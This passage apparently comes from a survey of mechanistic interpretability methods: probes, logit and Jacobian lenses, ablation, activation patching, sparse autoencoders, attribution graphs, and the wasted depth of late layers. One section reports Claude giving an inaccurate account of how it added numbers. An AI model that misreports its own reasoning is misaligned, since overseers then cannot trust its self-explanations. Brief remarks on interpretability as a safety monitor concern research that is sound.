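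As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are probably higher than they would be for realistic tasks, since XOR has only four combinations of inputs and so gives few chances to tell explanations apart. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects multiple interpretations to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

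One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Such an explanation may be enough for monitoring a model, but it is less useful for repairing one, because two explanations that fit the same behaviour can imply changes to different parts.

Work on language models supports a milder conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to produce D. The researchers searched for circuits separately on common and rare tokens, using an automated method that removes the connections that matter least. They found 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens were larger, which made it look as if the models copied rare tokens differently from common ones.

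In the Pythia models, the connections that seemed specific to one group of tokens also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token gave different circuits. As a check, the researchers trained small models that used two different rules, and their tests correctly told the two apart. The searches in the Pythia models therefore found different sets of parts that apparently carried out the same computation.

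### How far networks agree

Independently trained networks often develop similar features. Elhage and colleagues note that curve detectors appear reliably in image-recognition networks. Makou and colleagues list several studies that found the same structures in different language models, including "successor heads", which move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle, although in one of the seven, by Zhong and colleagues, most of the networks failed the test for circles. Networks also develop useful, recognisable steps that nobody specified, such as the rough transcript inside Ultravox and MuZero's map of positions and speeds.

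This agreement may arise because matrices make some formats much easier to use than others, and because a result that many later steps need is worth computing once in a form they can all use. A network that performs more tasks may also have less freedom in how it computes them. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations for networks trained on more logical operations at once, up to four. If the same holds for language models, which perform an enormous range of tasks, their steps may be less arbitrary than those of a network that only computes XOR.

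Convergence makes the search for internal steps much more practical, because a feature found in one model is a good guess for the next. Researchers still have to locate the feature again in each model, since two networks can represent the same thing along different directions. A failed search still isn't good evidence that a step is missing, because the model may compute the result in another format or by another route. Finding a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. In version two of the adder, a researcher could easily recover the input 3 from (8, −2), but the second stage uses only the 8.

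## Methods for recovering the steps a trained model takes

Some methods for studying a trained model only read its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Others change the activations and record the effect on the model's answer. Changing activations gives stronger evidence about the model's steps because it can show whether later layers use the information in them. Reading them takes less work, though, and usually comes first, since a researcher has to suspect that a step exists before testing it.

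### Probes

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a model's activations. To look for a carry in addition, they would run the model on thousands of sums, save the vector h at one layer each time, and label each vector according to whether the sum involves a carry. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns weights w and a constant b such that

w · h + b

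is positive when there is a carry and negative when there isn't. The result is an accuracy score on sums that the probe has not seen before. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where the carry becomes readable.

As Barez and colleagues explain, a highly accurate probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies its target, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech. A complicated probe may also work out the answer itself from other information in the vector. A standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 70% on random ones, the difference, called its selectivity, would be 25 percentage points. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the carry.

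One test of use is to erase the direction that the probe found and see whether the model does worse. Researchers call this amnesic probing. The erased vector is

h̃ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

The second version of the adder, which turned 3 and 5 into (8, −2) and then output the first number, shows how erasing a direction can mislead. A probe for the input 3 would average the two numbers, so w = (½, ½). Erasing that direction leaves (5, −5), and the adder outputs 5 instead of 8. The second stage uses only the first number, which the erasure changed as a side effect, but a researcher might conclude that it had been using the 3. A researcher might also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use some information, because the model may keep a second copy that leaves its output unchanged when the first is erased.

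The best-known probing result concerns BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Older language-processing systems were pipelines. Given "After Anna paid the waiter, she left", they labelled the parts of speech, worked out the grammar, recognised Anna as a person's name, determined who paid whom, and then connected "she" with Anna. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for these five steps inside BERT. Each probe received a weighted mix of BERT's layers and learned the weights during training, so the weights showed which layers helped most with each step. The steps appeared in the same order as in a pipeline. But in individual sentences, BERT sometimes revised an early decision after later layers resolved an ambiguity, which a one-way pipeline cannot do.

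Later work soon challenged this tidy picture. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but it also found that part-of-speech information was spread over more layers than the peak in accuracy suggested. It called the idea of a neatly ordered pipeline "not completely correct". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) repeats a more general criticism, that probes as elaborate as the ones used on BERT may learn the task themselves. The order in which information becomes readable may also differ from the order in which the model uses it.

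### The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens needs no training at all. Researchers take the residual stream at an intermediate layer and apply the model's own output layer to it, skipping everything in between:

scores at layer ℓ = W h_ℓ

Here W is the output layer's matrix. The result lists the tokens that the model already scores highest at that depth. Billa used this method to read the rough transcript inside Ultravox.

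The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate layer, assumes that the intermediate layer stores information in the format the output layer expects. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but often poor near the beginning. A variant called the tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final output. Because of this training, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer even at a layer that holds only an intermediate result.

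Anthropic's newer method, the Jacobian lens, avoids this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change to the vector at one layer shifts the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. If one leaves out some rescaling, the readout is

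scores at layer ℓ = W J_ℓ h_ℓ

If J leaves the vector unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. Averaging picks out words that the vector tends to make the model produce in many contexts, either immediately or later.

When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed the result of each step in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. This is among the clearest views any method has given of how a model breaks a task into steps.

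Another experiment in the paper shows that a model can use the same readable information for one task and not for another. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the question was, so reading the activations alone could not have shown which tasks used it. The researchers then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

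The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, the lens will probably miss some concepts and falsely report others. The review adds that the lens shows what a model has stored but little about how the model computed it. The review still finds the arithmetic result convincing, partly because a different method of finding the directions for the intermediate numbers identified the same layers.

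How well the lens works on other models is less clear. In *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens did better than it did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. These models are far smaller than Claude, so the failure does not refute the results above, but it is a reason to test the lens on a new model before relying on it.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a model and measuring how much worse it does. Researchers choose a part, such as an attention head, and replace its output with zero, with its average value, or with its value on an unrelated prompt. If M is the model's score on a task, then

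necessity = 1 − M(part removed) / M(whole model)

They can also do the reverse and neutralise everything except the chosen part:

sufficiency = M(only this part active) / M(whole model)

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. If removing five heads lowers this to 27%, their necessity is 0.7. If the model still gets 54% right with only those five heads active, their sufficiency is 0.6.

Ablation helped to establish one of the best-understood decompositions in language models, a two-step method of copying. In the sequence A B C A B, continuing the pattern gives C. An early attention head, called a previous-token head, adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of C contains the information that B came before it. At the second B, a later head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to C and copy it as the next token. In a model with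 two layers of attention, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the copying, and removing the induction heads weakens the model's ability to learn from patterns in its prompt. Barez and colleagues say that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models but the principle is the same.

Ablation can overstate or understate a part's importance. Setting a part to zero can do damage even if the part carried no information about the question, as happened with Yavuz's 12 neurons. Researchers usually address this by using a realistic value instead of zero and by comparing the damage with that from removing random parts of the same size. Backup routes can cause the opposite error by hiding the effect of removing a part that the model normally uses.

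These problems help explain why researchers rarely find a small set of parts that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a small set typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

Removing a whole class of information can show what a model uses it for. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest directions that the Jacobian lens identified at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still write fluently and interpret its input, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning.

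### Activation patching

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, requires two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the clean prompt could be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
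2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "Austin".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with the saved one, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probability of "Austin" again.

The patching score is the share of the difference that the copied activation restores:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose "Austin" has a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt, 0.05 on the corrupted one, and 0.65 after patching. Then the score is (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Patching a single activation restored 80% of the difference, so that activation probably carries something like "Texas". Repeating the test at each layer and token position maps where that information is.

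The score depends on the unit of measurement, and would be 0.93 if calculated from the logarithms of the same three probabilities. It also becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give almost the same probability. If their probabilities were 0.06 and 0.05, a patch that raised the probability to 0.07 would score 2, or 200%. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of corruption, ablation or score changed the results.

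Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a form of patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Researchers add the noise to the vectors for a name such as "Dallas", so that the model can no longer recognise it, and then restore the clean activations at one layer and position at a time. A high score means that restoring the activations there is enough to recover the answer, but it does not establish whether an engineer could correct the fact by changing the weights at that point.

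The main objection to patching is that it creates a state the model would never reach by itself. One activation comes from a sentence about Dallas and the rest from a sentence about Oakland, and the later layers may process the mixture abnormally. One reply is that a broken model should give a poor answer, whereas a good patch produces the specific new answer that the researchers predicted. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the Jacobian lens, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

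The direction for "spider" may already have contained a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weaker evidence. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number of legs. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* accepts this argument, but reports that on some questions in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective.

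Patching one connection at a time, instead of one part, lets researchers map a circuit. An automated method called ACDC works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose replacement makes little difference, which takes a separate run for every connection. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (slope of the score with respect to the activation) × (clean − corrupted activation)

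Attribution patching needs only two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. It loses accuracy because it relies on a slope, which describes the effect of a tiny change, while the difference between two prompts may be large.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that a certain head in layer 9 matters without showing what the head represents. Sparse autoencoders address this second problem by rewriting a crowded activation vector as a short list of features from their dictionary. A basic version computes

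a = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D a

where E and D are matrices. The list a has many more entries than h, but nearly all of them are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for making ĥ close to h and penalises it for using many features. Researchers then look at the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

The feature labels are human judgements, and the dictionary is not unique. What seems to be one concept may be split across several features, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start may produce different features. The reconstruction ĥ also never matches the activation h exactly, so it may leave out a step that the model needs.

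A more practical complaint about sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods often do as well. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether the autoencoders could help to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those used to train the detector. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less computation, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match them on several other tasks, including finding misleading correlations and low-quality data. They also list successes by other researchers, such as finding and removing a bias in a classifier, but each of these studies examined only one example in detail.

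The strongest defence of sparse autoencoders is that these tests gave the researchers a concept to look for and labelled examples of it, conditions that strongly favour probes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the hardest part is often thinking of the right hypothesis, and that methods which learn features without labels can reveal steps nobody would have guessed. This seems right for diagnosis, where researchers are often looking for an unexpected step, but it is a weaker argument for using sparse autoencoders as everyday monitors.

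### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active as a model chose one token, with arrows for their effects on each other and on the output. Anthropic introduced the current version in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It reads what goes into them and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features at a time. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well as its own.
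2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, and fix the attention patterns at the values that they had in the original.
4. Calculate the strength of each arrow. If a is the activity of a feature and w is the strength of its connection to a later one, the arrow's strength is a × w. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
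5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.

People then label the remaining features, group those with similar meanings, and test the resulting account by changing the same features in the original model.

Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's nodes while reducing the behaviour it explains by only about 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers leave most of these out of the simple diagrams they publish.

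### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They wanted to know whether the model worked out the state first when it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin".

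Tests on the original model supported this account. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a version of the sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. The researchers found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

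The model also used two parallel routes for addition. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other found the last digit from a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and had learned to do addition separately. A model's own account of its steps is therefore poor evidence about them.

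The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Such reuse makes repair harder, because an engineer who changed the feature to correct an arithmetic mistake might also change the dates in citations.

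### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are among the successes. The Dallas and addition examples therefore show that a model can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

One limitation is that the replacement model only imitates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases, on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. The error terms in step 3 make the final outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms, and because the method guarantees the match, it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. The best evidence comes from tests on the original model, such as the swap from Texas to California, but some of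 these tests needed unnaturally strong changes. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength.

The graphs also keep attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one word rather than another. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", an important interaction between the features for "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing where the heads attended, so the graph did not show it. Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues would treat a failure to find any problem in a model as only very modest evidence that it was safe.

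### Automated analysis and its benchmarks

Finding a circuit is now largely automatic, but explaining what its parts do still takes a good deal of expert time. In 2026, several groups tried giving this job to AI agents. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that examined each part of a known circuit, proposed explanations, and ran its own patching experiments to test them. They compared its conclusions with those of human researchers on six published circuits:

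| Task | Model | Parts in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Continue a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads |
| Give the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

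The agent's explanations were often close to the human ones but rarely matched them perfectly. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve on showing the same language model a fixed set of results and asking for an explanation once. The comparison with human explanations was also doubtful, because Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. Sometimes the human label looked wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in a test on 150 texts it gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time.

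Using circuits whose workings are already known avoids part of this problem. Researchers can write a short program, convert it into a transformer, and retrain it so that its weights look natural while its parts keep their roles. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 such circuits with 163 labelled parts. The best agents chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of the parts and correctly described the whole task for 83% of the circuits. Their detailed descriptions of the parts were much weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run.

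The circuits in that benchmark had only about two parts on average, so Khan and colleagues also studied a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, on sums of three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten parts in the circuit for that task.

Other benchmarks score how well methods find the circuit itself. *MIB* (2025) compares methods across a range of tasks and models, and notes that benchmarks with known circuits use relatively simple tasks because people built the circuits by hand. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examines whether the usual scores can rank the worse of two circuits of the same size higher. If so, a search that relies on these scores could find the right circuit and then discard it.

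Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. Barez and colleagues report that these models often reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer a plausible answer from it, without analysing anything the other model computed.

### Scale of model and length of computation

Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to models as large as Claude Opus 4.6, and once the matrices are calculated, each reading takes very little computation. Attribution graphs take more. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Outside Anthropic, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Goodfire's *Replicating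 Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used a replacement model that matched 59% of tokens, about as well as Anthropic's. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a four-billion-parameter model that processes images as well as text, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit.

The length of the computation is a harder limit. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows before pruning. When a graph makes sense, Lindsey and colleagues need one or two hours to understand it broadly, and longer to test that understanding. The clearest decompositions so far involve two or three hidden steps, as in the Dallas question and the sum that passed through 21 and 42.

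Current language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each token can depend on any earlier one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to such written reasoning, covering 30 uses of a carry from 23 addition problems. It treats the readings as descriptions of what the model was disposed to say, not as evidence that the model used the carry.

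## Measuring wasted and repeated computation across layers

Patching and attribution graphs explain one answer at a time, in terms of the model's individual parts. Researchers looking for wasted steps often remove a whole layer instead and measure how much the model's computation changes. By this measure, the second half of many language models seems to do surprisingly little. Showing that those layers are wasted is harder, because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which can make a useful layer look unimportant.

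### How much a layer adds

A layer's relative contribution is the size of what it adds to the residual stream, divided by the size of the stream itself:

contribution = ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, a and m are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP parts, and the bars stand for a vector's length. A layer that adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 50 has a contribution of 0.1.

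Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The layers' contributions stayed fairly steady through the first half, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the midpoint, most layers also switched from tending to cancel information already in the stream to tending to reinforce it.

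A layer's contribution relative to the stream would decline somewhat with depth even if every layer added equally new information. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream has length √n after n layers, so the next layer's relative contribution is 1/√n. That is 0.5 for the fifth layer and 0.16 for the 41st. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. The drop in Llama is too sudden for this gradual decline to explain alone, so something else must change near the middle.

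### Skipping a layer

Contribution measures size, and a small addition may still matter a great deal to the layers that follow. Csordás and colleagues therefore also removed layers one at a time:

1. Run a prompt normally and record what each layer adds to the stream.
2. Run it again, but pass the stream around layer s unchanged.
3. For each later layer l, compare what it adds in the two runs.

If u is what layer l adds in the normal run and ū is what it adds when layer s is missing, then

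effect of s on l = ‖u − ū‖ / ‖u‖

An effect of 0 means layer l behaves exactly as before. An effect of 1 means the change is as large as the layer's normal output. The researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so a layer needed only occasionally would still show up.

In a variant of the test, the researchers skipped layer s up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only on later tokens. This shows whether the layer computes something that later tokens reuse, such as a subtotal in a word problem.

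In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the layers after it. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. But late layers mattered about as much as early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers do important but largely independent work, refining the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens supports this, since its top five candidate tokens began to match the model's final ones at about the middle layer.

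Most of these results come from only ten problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. The researchers found similar patterns in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and weaker ones in two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series. By contrast, the early layers of a third Qwen model, Qwen 3 32B, mostly worked independently, and the model began combining information across tokens only at around layer 40.

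### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solved a problem by building each step on the last, a problem with more steps should need later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e on later tokens:

depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

If only layers 10 and 30 had any effect, and layer 10's was three times as large, the score would be 15. The researchers used 20 questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They also used a second dataset, whose questions combine different numbers of facts, and took 20 questions for each number. The score did not rise with difficulty in either dataset.

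They also asked whether a deeper model does anything new with its extra layers. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model, matched best. The researchers infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. However, they tested only this pair, and two layers can hold similar information even if the models computed it differently. Extra layers do seem to help, since greater depth predicted better benchmark scores across 132 models, even after the researchers controlled for width.

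Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to more models. Effective depth, in their sense, is the layer at which a model stops building up results and starts refining its prediction. They estimated it in three ways:

- Direction: the layer at which additions switch from cancelling the stream to reinforcing it.
- Distance: the layer at which the gap between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones falls below half its maximum.
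- Overlap: the layer at which the logit lens's top five candidates first share more than 30% with the final top five.

The table shows effective depth on GSM8K as a share of all layers. Each cell gives the base model's figure on the left and, on the right, the figure for a version trained to write long chains of thought.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Layers | Direction | Distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
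| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

Training on long chains of thought did not consistently increase effective depth, so models trained this way probably reason better because they write more steps rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. Hu and colleagues also found similar effective depths for everyday sentence completion, grade-school maths and competition maths. But their metrics are somewhat unstable, as they acknowledge. In the 32B base model, the layers that only refine the prediction make up 27% of the network by one estimate and 6% by another. One value, 0.07, would mean that the smallest reasoning model starts refining its answer almost immediately, which is hard to believe.

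A more controlled experiment partly contradicts the finding on difficulty. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The chains ranged from two to ten relationships, and each answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in one pass. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, answers became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did poorly at every length.

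Activation patching on the same task suggested that models generally use more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain is longer. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu's team missed such differences because the team compared very different tasks and averaged over many tokens. They call their own evidence in ordinary pretrained models "limited", but it is enough to rule out the general claim that models never use more depth for harder problems.

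### The same pattern in protein models

The weak second half also appears in models that don't predict the next word. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 variants from seven families of protein models, which are transformers that learn from sequences of amino acids. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden ones anywhere in the sequence. For the models that fill in hidden ones, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others.

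In most model families, skipping late layers had little effect on the rest of the computation, especially in larger models. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, a widely used family, many layers in the second half could be skipped with little effect on later layers. The researchers also tested how well each layer predicted the effects of mutations, using data from 217 laboratory experiments. In the larger ESM2 models, predictions were good by the middle layers and improved only slightly after that.

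ESM3, which processes a protein's structure as well as its sequence, was the main exception. Its mutation predictions barely improved over the first 60% of its layers, and most of the improvement came after that. In the early layers, its representations of sequence and structure were very similar, and Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers bring the two into a common format. If so, layers that don't improve the predictions themselves may still prepare the input for layers that do. In the ProGen3 family, the late layers were also weak, but they did not get weaker as the models got larger.

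### Whether a weak layer is a wasted one

Pruning, the permanent removal of layers, is the most direct test of waste. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B could be removed before its performance on question-answering tests collapsed. But the model got worse at predicting the next token in ordinary text in proportion to the share of layers removed, so those layers had been doing something that the question-answering tests did not measure.

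Pruning layers reduces performance more on maths than on factual recall. According to Csordás and colleagues, earlier studies that skipped or swapped layers all found that models were generally robust to these changes, except on maths. This may be because maths needs long chains of internal steps, or because a written solution leaves more chances for error. Suppose pruning lowers the accuracy of each token from 99.9% to 99%. The chance of getting 100 tokens right in a row then falls from about 90% to 37%, while accuracy on a one-token factual answer falls by less than one percentage point. The greater damage to maths therefore doesn't prove that the removed layers were building on one another's results.

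Late layers can also be similar without being idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use "effective depth" in a different sense, for the number of clearly distinct states the stream passes through:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D is 1 if all the states are identical and L if they are unrelated. The researchers tested 16 language models. Those with at least seven billion parameters had D values between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers, so much of their computation appears to be wasted.

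However, Gahtan and colleagues prove that even a model with L layers that all add completely different information would score only 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Each state contains everything added before it, so after 40 equal additions, one more changes the total very little. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20% to 44% below this ideal value, mainly because their layers made similar additions. The layers therefore repeat some computation, but far less than the raw scores suggest. Gahtan and colleagues warn against using the measure to decide which layers to prune.

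Repetition may be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that many layers act like an ensemble, a group of similar predictors whose errors partly cancel out. If 40 people guess the number of sweets in a jar, leaving out one guess barely changes the average, but the average is still more reliable than one person's guess. On this account, removing any single layer would do little harm, even though the model needs the group. Skipping one layer at a time would also miss any work that another layer takes over, as backup attention heads do.

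Studies of individual circuits also fit poorly with the idea that a network's second half merely refines probabilities. Induction heads build on an earlier layer's output, and Claude Opus 4.5 computed its three-step sum in the last third of the network. The models differ, so both findings could be right. Vector length can also miss an intermediate result, which may occupy only one direction among thousands. When Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's output from the input to one later layer at a time, they too found scattered pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer built directly on the earlier one.

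The late layers may still be inefficient despite these objections. If skipping a layer has little effect, that is a reason to look for waste, but it isn't enough to establish it. Stronger evidence would be a smaller model, or one with the layer removed, that did just as well on the full range of tasks.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use that phrase for the weakness of late layers and blame it on normalisation, the rescaling of vectors to a standard size. Most current models rescale the stream before each part of a layer and then add the output to the original, unscaled stream:

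h′ = h + F(LN(h))

F is the attention or MLP part and LN is the rescaling. This arrangement, Pre-LN, makes training stable but lets the stream keep growing. Later layers receive inputs of standard size, so they produce outputs that are small compared with the stream, and in the extreme case h′ is almost the same as h. The original transformer used Post-LN, which rescales after the addition:

h′ = LN(h + F(h))

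Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they applied layer normalisation. With Pre-LN, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. With Post-LN, the early layers were dispensable but the late ones were important, a pattern that *Mix-LN* (2024) had already reported. This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects where weak layers occur, but weaker evidence for their claim that Pre-LN is the root cause, since the Post-LN model had weak layers too. Their larger Post-LN models failed to train properly.

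Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the rescaled input by the square root of the layer's number ℓ:

h′ = h + F(LN(h) / √ℓ)

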